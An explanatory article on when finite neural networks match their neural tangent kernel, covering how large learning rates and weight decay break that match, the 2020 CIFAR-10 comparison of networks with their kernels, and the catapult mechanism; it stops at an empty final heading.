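# Why large learning rates and weight decay break the match between finite neural networks and the neural tangent kernel

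## What does it mean for a trained network to match its neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes a neural network's output on another. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, as the network's layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random starting weights and stays the same throughout training. In that limit, the network makes the same predictions as a kernel method, a learning algorithm that predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. This result is appealing because kernel methods have a well-developed theory and deep networks mostly do not.

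Whether a finite-width network behaves like its neural tangent kernel (NTK) depends on its width n, the number of units in each hidden layer, and on how it is trained. The network matches its NTK if the difference between their predictions goes to zero as n grows. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error on the training set. The learning rate η controls the length of each step. Many training recipes add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Either weight decay or a large learning rate can break the match, even in very wide networks.

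### How one training step changes the outputs

Let f(x) be the network's output on input x, taken here to be a single number, and let θ stand for the list of all its weights. The training set has m inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The squared loss is

L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Write rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i, and ∇f(xᵢ) for the list of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The gradient of L is then Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ), so one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

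Δθ = −η Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

What does this do to the output at some input x, inside or outside the training set? To first order the change is ∇f(x) · Δθ, which gives

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

If the NTK Θ(x, x′) is large and positive, a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises the output at x. If it is zero, training on x′ does not change the output at x.

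The derivation works for any differentiable model, but it doesn't simplify anything by itself. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three problems with Θ: it is a sum with as many terms as the network has parameters, it is random because the initial weights are random, and it changes whenever the weights do. The first-order expansion also drops a term proportional to η² and to the second derivatives of f. Large width makes the randomness, the change and the dropped term small.

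### Why the kernel stays constant in a wide network

The smallest useful example, which Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, work through, has one hidden layer and no bias terms. Leaving out constants, its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼ · x),

where j runs over the n hidden units, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and every weight starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1. The derivative of f with respect to the output weight vⱼ is φ(uⱼ · x)/√n. The derivatives with respect to the input weights uⱼ carry the same factor 1/√n. So a training run that changes the output by an ordinary amount moves each weight by only about 1/√n.

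With n = 10,000 units, each weight has a typical size of 1 and moves by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Gradient descent pushes all 10,000 units in helpful directions, so together they change the output by about 1, which is enough to fit a label. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes this as constructive interference, in which tiny changes add up in the output without altering its derivatives.

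The kernel of this network is an average over hidden units:

Θ(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [ φ(uⱼ · x) φ(uⱼ · x′) + vⱼ² φ′(uⱼ · x) φ′(uⱼ · x′) (x · x′) ].

At the start of training, the kernel is an average of n independent random terms, so it differs from its expected value by only about 1/√n. Two wide networks with different random weights therefore start with almost the same kernel. During training, each term shifts by about 1/√n, at least for smooth φ, so the average shifts by no more than about that much. The second derivatives of f are also of size 1/√n, so the dropped η² term stays small in a wide network even when η is not small.

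The kernel stays nearly constant only if the weights move little, which requires the errors to shrink quickly, which in turn requires the kernel to stay nearly constant. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved the full argument for two-layer networks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof avoids the circularity by considering the first moment at which the weights would leave a small region around their starting point. Up to that moment, the kernel has barely changed and the errors decay exponentially. The total distance the weights have moved is therefore less than the distance to the region's edge, so they never leave the region.

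Width is only one way to get this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named it lazy training and traced it to scale. Their criterion for squared loss is that

(distance of the initial outputs from the labels) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

should be much smaller than 1. Multiply the output of any smooth model by a large factor α, while keeping the initial output near zero, and this ratio falls as 1/α. The model then fits its labels before its derivatives have had time to change. For the one-hidden-layer network above, with its prefactor 1/√n, the ratio falls as 1/√n. With a prefactor of 1/n it does not fall at all, and the weights have to travel a real distance. Training of that sort is feature learning: the hidden activations and the kernel change by an amount that survives at infinite width.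 Its opposite, in which the kernel barely changes, is the kernel regime.

For many networks, increasing the size of the initial weights has a similar effect to increasing α. A network is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its weights by a positive number a multiplies its output by aᵏ. A k-layer ReLU network without biases has this property (ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. Chizat and colleagues showed that homogeneous networks become lazier as their initial weights grow, provided the initial output stays bounded.

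### Kernel regression and the critical learning rate

Once the kernel is constant, training is a linear problem. Collect the m training errors into a vector r and the values Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ) into an m × m matrix, also written Θ. Each step then gives

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηΘ) rₜ.

The eigenvectors of Θ are patterns of error across the training set, or error modes, and they evolve independently. A mode with eigenvalue λᵢ shrinks or grows by the factor (1 − ηλᵢ) at every step. For small η the modes with large eigenvalues disappear first. If all of them shrink, the network ends at

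f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the initial network, X the set of training inputs and y the vector of labels. This is kernel regression, fitted to whatever the initial network left unexplained. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* points out that averaging over random starts removes f₀ and leaves Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y, the mean prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks trained for ever. Nothing in that expression refers to a weight.

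The modes do not always shrink. The factor (1 − ηλᵢ) has absolute value below 1 only when η is less than 2/λᵢ. The largest eigenvalue, written λ from here on, sets the tightest limit, and the critical learning rate is 2/λ. With λ = 2 it equals 1:

- η = 0.9 gives the factor 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. An error of 1 becomes −0.8, then 0.64, then −0.51, and after 20 steps about 0.01.
- η = 1.1 gives the factor 1 − 2.2 = −1.2. An error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and after 20 steps about 38.

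In both cases each step overshoots the target, so the error changes sign. The overshoot shrinks with each step if the learning rate is below the critical rate and grows if it is above.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, use a slightly stricter limit in their theorem, 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues. Below it the slowest mode governs the decay of the whole error, which makes the proof simpler. When the smallest eigenvalue is tiny, as it often is, the two limits are practically the same. (Where a loss is averaged over the m examples instead of summed, λ has to be divided by m.)

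### The formula, the linearized network and the real one

The infinite-width NTK has a formula that depends on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its initial weights. Researchers can compute it recursively, layer by layer, without building a network.

The linearized network starts from an actual finite network with one particular draw of weights θ₀, and replaces it by its first-order Taylor expansion:

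f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

The linearized network is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input x. Its kernel never changes and equals the empirical NTK at initialization, which is the kernel computed from the original finite network before training. We can train it by gradient descent, like any other model.

Then there is the trained finite network itself, whose empirical NTK is free to move.

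The linearized network differs from the formula because its initial weights are random. This gap exists before training and is of order 1/√n. The trained network starts out identical to the linearized one and diverges from it only during training. Lee and colleagues measured this second gap in networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 handwritten digits. The kernel's relative change fell roughly as 1/n, faster than their proof guarantees. This is consistent with their finding that the empirical kernel tracked training more accurately than the formula did for a network of width 2,048 trained on 256 images of horses and planes. A finite network can therefore deviate from the infinite-width prediction while staying in the kernel regime.

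Large learning rates and weight decay mainly affect the gap that opens between the network and its kernel during training. The close agreement in the 2019 experiments isn't evidence about large rates, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose rates small enough for training to approximate a continuous flow.

### Conventions that change the numbers

There are two common ways to place the width factors. In the NTK parameterization, weights start with variance of order 1 and each layer multiplies its sum by 1/√n, as in the example above. In the standard parameterization, which most practitioners use, the factor is instead in the initial weights, which start with variance of order 1/n. Both give the same initial function, but each standard weight is √n times smaller than its NTK counterpart, so the output is √n times more sensitive to it and the sum of squared derivatives is n times larger.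 A learning rate η₀ in the NTK parameterization therefore corresponds to about η₀/n in the standard one. At width 2,048, for example, a rate of 1 becomes roughly 0.0005. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) notes that the rates in NTK guarantees are usually small for this reason. If a standard network is widened at a fixed learning rate, that rate will eventually exceed the critical value. Weight-decay coefficients also need converting, because the same coefficient ρ penalizes standard weights n times less.

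The match also depends on the loss. Everything above used squared loss, for which the error is output minus label and training has a finite target. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy loss. The network produces one score, or logit, per class; a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities; and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The kernel still converts errors into changes in output, but the error is now a probability minus a label. Because probabilities are not linear in the logits, the factor (1 − ηλ) no longer describes each step, and 2/λ is no longer the exact limit on the learning rate. The loss also reaches zero only at infinite logits, so the logits keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Lee and colleagues found that agreement with the linearized network became much worse late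 in training if the two had drifted apart before this growth began. The drift came later in wider networks.

### The conditions of the theorem

Jacot and colleagues let the widths go to infinity over a fixed training time, with the learning rate going to zero so that training becomes a continuous flow. Their result implies that for any fixed amount of training, the kernel of a wide enough network barely changes, but the kernel of a given network may not stay fixed if training continues indefinitely. Lee and colleagues proved a stronger result for squared loss. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive and the learning rate is below a critical value, a network of width n trained with ordinary discrete steps stays within order 1/√n of its linearization for all time. This is because the errors decay geometrically, so the weight updates shrink towards zero.

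The proofs are a poor guide to how wide a network must be to match its neural tangent kernel. With explicit constants, Zhu's bound requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 training examples, and at least 10¹⁶ for 32. Experiments found agreement at width 2,048, which no such bound comes close to predicting. In the 2019 experiments, the error grew with the size of the training set.

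For a trained network to match its neural tangent kernel, its width must go to infinity while the number of training steps stays fixed, and the learning rate must stay below 2/λ. Only the training error can act on the weights, so there can be no weight decay pulling them toward zero.

A large learning rate violates the condition on η. When η exceeds 2/λ, the linearized network diverges at any width, so it has no final prediction for the real network to match. A real network whose loss rises at first can then converge only if its kernel changes.

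Weight decay violates the condition on outside forces. An anchored penalty, (ρ/2) times the squared distance of the weights from their initial values, does not break the theory. It turns kernel regression into kernel ridge regression, replacing Θ⁻¹ with (Θ + ρI)⁻¹. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that ordinary weight decay instead penalizes distance from the origin. In the NTK parameterization, it multiplies every weight by (1 − ηρ) at each step, a factor that does not depend on n, and the kernel shrinks along with the weights.

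## What did the first large comparison of finite networks and kernels measure?

The claim that large learning rates and weight decay break the match comes from an experiment in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). Lee and colleagues compared trained networks with the kernels of their infinitely wide counterparts on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured test accuracy, the percentage of unseen images that a model classifies correctly. Their evidence about the kernel regime is indirect because they did not measure how much the kernel changed during training.

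### Three networks and two changes

The experiment used three simple ReLU networks. The fully connected network had three layers. The two convolutional networks had eight layers, each with 512 filters, or channels, of size 3 × 3 that slide across the image. They differed only near the output. The flattened network has a separate output weight for every channel at every position in the image. The pooled network first averages each channel over the whole image, so moving an object sideways barely changes its output.

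Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 images with squared loss, chose settings on a validation set of another 5,000, and tested on 10,000. In the base case, the learning rate was at or below the critical value, there was no weight decay, and training continued until the network had fitted the training set. They then allowed learning rates up to 32 times the critical value, weight decay coefficients from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, or both. They also regularized each kernel with a tuned ridge term.

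| Network and parameterization | Base | Large rate | Weight decay | Both | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Infinite-width NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, standard | 47.82 | 49.07 | 49.82 | 55.32 | 3.25 | 7.50 | 58.05 |
| Fully connected, NTK | 46.16 | 48.14 | 54.27 | 55.11 | 10.09 | 8.95 | 58.28 |
| Flattened, standard | 56.68 | 62.16 | 57.15 | 62.16 | 5.95 | 5.48 | 66.64 |
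| Flattened, NTK | 60.73 | 60.73 | 61.30 | 76.93 | 0.57 | 16.20 | 66.78 |
| Pooled, standard | 80.26 | 80.93 | 81.67 | 83.69 | 2.08 | 3.43 | 76.97 |
| Pooled, NTK | 80.61 | 82.44 | 81.17 | 82.44 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 77.00 |

The most striking result was for the flattened network in NTK parameterization, where a large learning rate alone gained nothing, weight decay alone gained about half a point, and the two together gained 16.20 points. That took the network from 6 points below its kernel to 10 points above it.

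The joint gain was more than the sum of the separate gains in all but three cases in Lee and colleagues' table, although they reported only two exceptions. The three are the fully connected and pooled networks in NTK parameterization and the flattened network in standard parameterization, where the separate gains add up to 5.95 points and the joint gain is 5.48. Even where the interaction is positive, it is usually modest. In standard parameterization it is 4.25 points for the fully connected network and 1.35 for the pooled one, and the impression of a very strong interaction comes mostly from one network.

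### What the search hides

Several numbers in the table are identical to two decimals. For example, the flattened NTK network scored 60.73 both in the base case and with large learning rates allowed, almost certainly because the search picked the same run twice. In the "large rate" setting, the search could choose rates above the critical value, but it could still choose a smaller one if that did better on the validation images. The weight-decay search likewise included a coefficient of zero.

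The reported scores therefore never show the harm a setting can do. The flattened network's 60.73 means only that no large rate beat the base run on validation data, and large rates may still have changed the network. Selection also explains two of the three exceptions, the flattened standard network and the pooled NTK network. For both, the joint search returned the same score as the large-rate search, so the shortfall equals the gain from weight decay alone.

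The table has no error bars, but one comparison gives a rough measure of the noise. Allowing training to stop early only adds runs to choose from, so it should not lower the score. Yet the pooled standard network's score with weight decay fell from 81.67 to 81.10, so differences of half a point mean little.

Early stopping matters much more for the 16-point gain. All the scores in the table above come from networks that had fitted the training set. When Lee and colleagues dropped that requirement, weight decay at or below the critical rate took the flattened NTK network to 75.85, almost as far as both changes together. With early stopping allowed throughout, the gains over the original base case were 0.85 for a large rate, 15.12 for weight decay and 16.74 for both. The interaction shrinks from 15.6 points to less than 1. (They gave no score for the base case with early stopping, which would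 raise this figure slightly if it were above 60.73.)

So the network could reach the high accuracy with a small learning rate, but it needed a large one to also fit the training set. This is probably because the useful decay coefficients at small rates are strong enough to stop the network from fitting all its labels, though the accuracies alone can't confirm this.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on learning rate and weight decay. They trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes and recorded how much the final accuracy varied. With batches of 128 images and a learning rate of 0.001, it varied by 26.5 points. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 reduced the spread to 23.8 points, and then adding weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 reduced it to 0.3.

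Das and colleagues explain this through the product of the learning rate η, the decay coefficient ρ and the number of steps K. Weight decay multiplies a weight's starting value by about exp(−ηρK). At a learning rate of 0.01, a coefficient of 0.001 made ηρK about 0.94, which leaves 39% of the starting value, and the spread was still 17.4 points. A coefficient of 0.005 made ηρK about 4.7, which leaves 1%, and the spread fell below 1 point. The same coefficient therefore shrinks the starting value faster at a larger learning rate. This can only partly explain the 2020 experiment, where small-rate runs needed more steps to fit the data, which gave decay more time to act. The 2026 networks also used batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer and makes the network insensitive to the size of most of its weights.

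### Comparing networks with their own linearizations

Lee and colleagues trained linearized versions of the fully connected and flattened networks, with and without weight decay. A linearized network has the same width as the real one, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the changing kernel.

The flattened network in NTK parameterization scored 60.73 in the base case and its linearization scored 55.88, a difference of about 5 points. With weight decay and early stopping, they scored 75.85 and 58.50, a difference of about 17 points. Neither case used a learning rate above the critical value. This comparison is better evidence that weight decay breaks the match than anything in the main table, because both models had the same width and the same regularization options. In standard parameterization, the difference grew from about 4 points to 9.

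The result is less clear for the fully connected network. With weight decay and early stopping, the network was 2.5 points ahead of its linearization in NTK parameterization but about 1 point behind in standard parameterization.

This comparison is impossible at large learning rates because the linearized network diverges. A real network can avoid diverging if its kernel shrinks soon enough, which researchers call the catapult mechanism, but the accuracies don't show whether that happened in these runs.

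The pooled network had evidently departed from its linearization before either change. In the base case, the real network fitted its training data, but after 14 million steps the linearized one had reached only 86% training accuracy in standard parameterization and 80% in NTK parameterization. The linearized network's kernel has many very small eigenvalues, and the corresponding error modes take extremely long to disappear. The real network didn't have this problem, so its kernel had probably changed, even at or below the estimated critical learning rate.

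As a further control, Lee and colleagues trained the flattened network at four times the critical rate with an anchored penalty instead of ordinary weight decay, and found no improvement at any strength. This is consistent with a proof by Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, that in the kernel regime a vanishingly weak anchored penalty leaves the solution of gradient descent unchanged, while ordinary decay shifts it.

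### Fully connected kernels beat their networks

The fully connected networks scored 46 to 48 in the base case and about 55 with both changes, still below the roughly 58 that their kernels scored. The experiment therefore does not show that finite networks generally do better than their kernels once they stop matching them.

Here the two changes brought the networks' accuracy closer to the kernel's. That does not mean the networks behaved more like the kernel, since two models can have the same accuracy but misclassify different images.

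One reviewer asked whether three layers were too few for a fully connected network to learn useful features. Lee and colleagues replied that shallow fully connected networks perform best on CIFAR-10 and that they tend not to learn useful representations with simple training. Another reviewer objected that much deeper residual networks reach about 90% accuracy. Lee and colleagues replied that a good residual network reaches about 86% without data augmentation (training on flipped and shifted copies of the images), which is not far above the pooled network. They added that the study needed simple architectures whose kernels researchers could compute.

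### Averaging networks to get back to the kernel

Much of the fully connected networks' deficit in the base case comes from their random starting weights. To reduce this effect, Lee and colleagues trained an ensemble, a group of 64 copies with different starting weights, and averaged their outputs. They trained the copies at the estimated critical rate and without weight decay.

The fully connected ensembles scored 58.11 in standard parameterization and 58.14 in NTK parameterization, within 0.2 points of their kernels. A single network scored 10 to 12 points lower. Ensembles of linearized networks also scored close to the kernels, at 57.85 and 58.04.

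Theory predicts this for models whose features do not change. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of randomly drawn features. They proved that if each model has more features than training examples and no ridge penalty, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a small ridge penalty, the predictions are approximately equal. A linearized network is this general kind of model, and its features are the derivatives at its starting weights.

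Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained three-layer networks of width 1,000 to fit polynomials and varied how strongly they learned features. A single network close to the kernel regime always did worse than the infinite-width NTK, but the error of an ensemble of 20 such networks approached the kernel's. Ensembles of feature-learning networks instead approached a different infinite-width limit, in which features still change during training.

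An ensemble can therefore serve as a rough test of why a network's accuracy differs from the kernel's. If averaging brings the accuracy back to the kernel's, the difference was mostly due to random starting weights, but if the ensemble ends up well above the kernel, the difference has another cause.

The pooled ensembles scored 84.15 and 85.22, while their kernels scored 77. The flattened ensemble scored 67.30 in standard parameterization, close to its kernel's 66.64, but 71.32 in NTK parameterization, where its kernel scored 66.78. Centering, which subtracts each network's initial output so that its output starts at zero, lowered the NTK-parameterized flattened ensemble's score to 67.23. This agrees with Chizat and colleagues' criterion that a network stays closer to its linearization when its initial outputs are closer to the labels.

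Preprocessing also affects the comparison. Regularized whitening, which removes most of the correlation between neighbouring pixels, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%. With the same preprocessing, the pooled networks scored 84.9% and 83.8% in the base case, so their lead over the kernel fell from more than 3 points to 1.7 and 0.6. The difference in accuracy therefore depends on how well the data suit the kernel as well as on how far the network has moved from it.

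### Sensitivity to shifted images

Another experiment examined behaviour instead of overall accuracy. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a shifted image produces shifted activations. Sharing filters does not affect the predictions of an infinitely wide flattened network, so a finite flattened network that benefits from it must behave differently from its infinite-width limit.

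Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting and cropping the test images. A wide flattened network lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, which has no shared filters. A narrower flattened network, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly. Both flattened networks were trained at the estimated critical learning rate, so a large learning rate didn't cause the difference. But they differed in both width and weight decay, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

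With data augmentation and early stopping, the flattened NTK network scored 83.92 without either change and 85.63 with both. The gain fell from more than 16 points to less than 2, perhaps because the network learned from the shifted copies much of what weight decay had helped it learn from the original images.

### How accurate was the critical rate?

Lee and colleagues estimated the critical rate from the empirical NTK of 16 random training images, using the Neural Tangents function *neural_tangents.predict.max_learning_rate*. This function assumes squared loss averaged over the batch and the outputs, so the critical rate becomes 2 × batch size × number of outputs / λ.

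A small sample tends to make this estimate too low. Suppose the kernel equals 1 between an image and itself and 0.2 between any two different images. For m images and a single output, the largest eigenvalue divided by m is then 0.2 + 0.8/m. With 45,000 images this is very close to 0.2, and the critical rate is 10. With 16 images it is 0.25, and the estimate is 8. In this example, a base run at the estimated rate would be below the real limit, and a run at twice that rate would be above it. The sampling error therefore doesn't undermine the comparison, but it rules out any conclusion about rates very near the critical value.

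### Scaling weight decay by layer

Weight decay helped the fully connected network more in NTK parameterization than in standard parameterization. With early stopping, the same was true of the flattened network. This happens because the same weight decay coefficient penalizes weights less in standard parameterization, by a factor that varies by layer.

In a layer whose units have N inputs each, an NTK weight w corresponds to a standard weight W = w/√N. Leaving out the constant for the initial variance, the penalty on the layer is

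(ρ/2) Σ w² = (ρN/2) Σ W².

To give a standard network the same penalty, the decay coefficient in each layer has to be ρN instead of ρ.

In the flattened network, N varies widely between layers. A unit in the first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 inputs, since the image has three colour channels. A unit in the later convolutional layers has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608, and one in the output layer has 32 × 32 × 512 = 524,288. As a result, the NTK penalty, measured in standard weights, is about 19,000 times stronger on the output layer than on the first, whereas ordinary weight decay uses the same coefficient for both.

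Lee and colleagues proposed using the layer-wise coefficients in standard networks and found that this improved accuracy at large learning rates. This change makes only the penalty the same in the two parameterizations. The relative sizes of the training steps in each layer still differ, so training follows a different path.

Later work has also tied weight decay to width, though not to test the match with the NTK. Engineers often tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, using a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parameterization (μP). These rules aim to keep the changes in hidden activations the same size at every width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that in practical settings such as language models, the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of training, and that afterwards weight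 decay keeps the changes stable across widths. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) adjusts decay with width to preserve how strongly each part of the network amplifies its input. Both papers treat the decay coefficient as something that has to change with width.

### The same experiment with cross-entropy loss

Lee and colleagues repeated the finite-network experiments with cross-entropy loss. They allowed early stopping whenever they used a large learning rate or weight decay, so the fair comparison is with the early-stopped results for squared loss.

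For the flattened network in NTK parameterization, switching from squared loss to cross-entropy raised the base accuracy from 60.73% to 67.13%. With cross-entropy, a large learning rate added 6.10 points, compared with 0.85 under squared loss, and weight decay added 5.80, compared with 15.12. Using both added 6.92 points, far less than the sum of their separate gains. The final accuracy was 74.05%, below the 77.47% reached with squared loss.

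The fully connected networks did better with cross-entropy. With both changes, they scored 57.64 in standard parameterization and 58.99 in NTK parameterization, about the same as their kernels. The kernels' clear advantage therefore came partly from training the networks with squared loss. Together, the two changes improved the pooled networks by less than 1 point.

The learning rates in these runs were one, four or eight times a critical value calculated for squared loss. That value is not an exact limit for cross-entropy, so a rate four times as large may not affect the kernel in the same way under both losses.

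## How does a learning rate above the critical value change the kernel?

A linearized network diverges above the critical learning rate 2/λ, but real networks often train successfully at such rates. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) explained why in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. The growing error shrinks the kernel, which raises the critical rate. Once the critical rate exceeds the learning rate η, the error decays. They named this the catapult mechanism because the steps throw the weights out of a steep region of the loss into a flatter one.

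### Two equations for the output and the kernel

The mechanism already appears in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has one hidden layer of n units and no nonlinearity, and it trains on a single example, the input x = 1 with label y = 0. Let u be the list of its n input weights and v the list of its n output weights. The output is

f = (u · v)/√n,

and the squared loss is f²/2. The derivatives of f are v/√n with respect to u, and u/√n with respect to v. With only one example the kernel is a single number, the sum of the squared derivatives:

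λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n.

If every weight starts as a random draw with variance 1, then λ starts near 2 and f has a typical size of 1, whatever the width.

One step of gradient descent gives

u′ = u − (ηf/√n) v and v′ = v − (ηf/√n) u.

To get the new output, multiply out u′ · v′ and divide by √n. The cross terms contain |u|² + |v|², which is nλ, and the last term contains u · v, which is √n f. The result is

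f′ = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f.

To get the new kernel, add the squared lengths of u′ and v′ and divide by n:

λ′ = λ − 4ηf²/n + η²f²λ/n = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

Both equations are exact. (The lecture notes by Bahri and colleagues misprint the first η in the kernel equation as η².) The factor 1 − ηλ governs the linearized network. The real network differs from its linearization only in the terms divided by n.

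### Three ranges of learning rate

When η is below 2/λ, the absolute value of 1 − ηλ is below 1, so f shrinks geometrically and the sum of f² over training stays of order 1. The kernel's total change is therefore of order 1/n. With n = 1000 and η = 0.9, starting from λ = 2 and f = 1, the kernel ends at about 1.994. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this range of learning rates the lazy phase.

When the learning rate is between 2/λ and 4/λ, a range called the catapult phase, f grows at first. Every step also lowers the kernel λ, because ηλ − 4 is negative, and λ falls faster as f gets larger. Training cannot settle until ηλ is below 2, because if f became small while ηλ was still above 2, the η²f²/n term would be negligible and f would start growing again. f also stays bounded. Since 2|u · v| is never more than |u|² + |v|², the size of f is at most √n λ/2, and λ is falling.

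When the learning rate η exceeds 4/λ, ηλ − 4 becomes positive. The kernel then grows at every step where the error is nonzero, which makes the next step even less stable, and training diverges.

### A worked case

The example in the table starts from n = 1000, λ = 2, η = 1.5 and f = 1. The critical rate is 1 and the upper limit is 2, so η is in the middle of the catapult phase. The multiplier is the factor by which the next step multiplies f.

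| Step | Output f | Loss f²/2 | Kernel λ | Multiplier | Output of the linearized network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | −2.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 | −1.99 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 7.9 | 1.99 | −1.95 | 4 |
| 3 | −7.76 | 30.1 | 1.97 | −1.82 | −8 |
| 4 | 14.10 | 99.4 | 1.87 | −1.36 | 16 |
| 5 | −19.23 | 184.9 | 1.52 | −0.45 | −32 |
| 6 | 8.59 | 36.9 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 64 |
| 7 | 2.74 | 3.8 | 0.22 | 0.69 | −128 |
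| 8 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 256 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 1,048,576 |

For three steps the network and its linearization are hard to tell apart. The loss then climbs to about 370 times its starting value, the kernel collapses within two steps, and f decays smoothly toward the label.

The output starts to shrink just before the kernel falls below 1.33, the threshold for stability. At step 5, ηλ is still 2.28, which would make a linearized network's error grow. The η²f²/n term adds 0.83 at that step, which changes the multiplier from −1.28 to −0.45. This effect is temporary because the term vanishes along with f, but by the next step the kernel is well below 1.33.

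The kernel falls far past 1.33 because the sum u + v and the difference u − v both become short. With c = ηf/√n, each step multiplies the sum by (1 − c) and the difference by (1 + c). While f alternates in sign, each of these two vectors stretches on one step and shrinks on the next. If c kept the same size, two steps would multiply both by 1 − c², which is almost exactly 1 for small f. At step 5, however, c is −0.91, so the difference shrinks to 9% of its length while the sum nearly doubles. After that f stays positive, and the sum shrinks at every step until it is as long as the small remaining difference, at which point f = 0.

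Lewkowycz and colleagues describe the process as shrinking the part of each layer's weights that is perpendicular to the other layer's. They suggest that this aligns the hidden activations with the gradients flowing back to them, which may help networks generalize. In the worked example, the alignment is brief. At step 6, u and v are nearly equal, but fitting a label of 0 requires u · v = 0, so they end up perpendicular again but much shorter.

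The length of the full weight vector, √(nλ), falls from about 45 to about 11, so the vector moves by at least 34, compared with about 1 in the lazy phase. The proof that the kernel stays constant relies on the weights staying in a small region around their starting point, and a catapult moves them out of that region.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, so every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly. These points form a valley, and the curvature across it is w₁² + w₂². At w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1/3, the curvature is about 9.1 and the critical rate is 0.22. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the curvature is 2 and the critical rate is 1. Gradient descent with η = 0.5 cannot settle at the first point, but it can settle further along the valley, where the curvature is below 4. The linearized network has the same curvature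 everywhere, so gradient descent cannot move to a flatter region.

### Why it takes about log n steps

Each step changes the kernel by (ηf²/n)(4 − ηλ). While f is near 1, this change is about 1/n, which is too small to matter. It becomes comparable to the kernel itself only once f reaches order √n.

It gets there exponentially. Early in training each step multiplies the size of f by about ηλ − 1, so the number of steps needed is roughly

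log(√n) / log(ηλ − 1).

In the worked case, ηλ − 1 = 2 and √1000 is about 2⁵, which gives five steps, matching the step at which the output peaked. A network a million units wide would need ten steps, and one a trillion units wide would need twenty.

The wait is longer near the critical rate. With ηλ = 2.1, the output grows by only 10% a step, so a network of width 1000 needs about 36 steps. Convergence is also slow just below the critical rate, because the error shrinks by only a small fraction each step. Lewkowycz and colleagues predicted that the convergence time grows as one over the distance from the critical rate on both sides, and their measurements at width 16,000 came close to this.

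The catapult is consistent with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues because the number of steps it takes grows with log n, whereas the theorem fixes the training time and then takes the width n to infinity. After any fixed number of steps, a sufficiently wide network is still in the early rows of the table, where f has grown but λ has not moved, so the catapult does not appear in the limit. If the number of steps instead grows in proportion to log n, the catapult finishes at every width, and the kernel falls by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. This second limit seems more relevant to practice, since training usually runs for far more than twenty steps.

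### Why corrections in powers of 1/n fail

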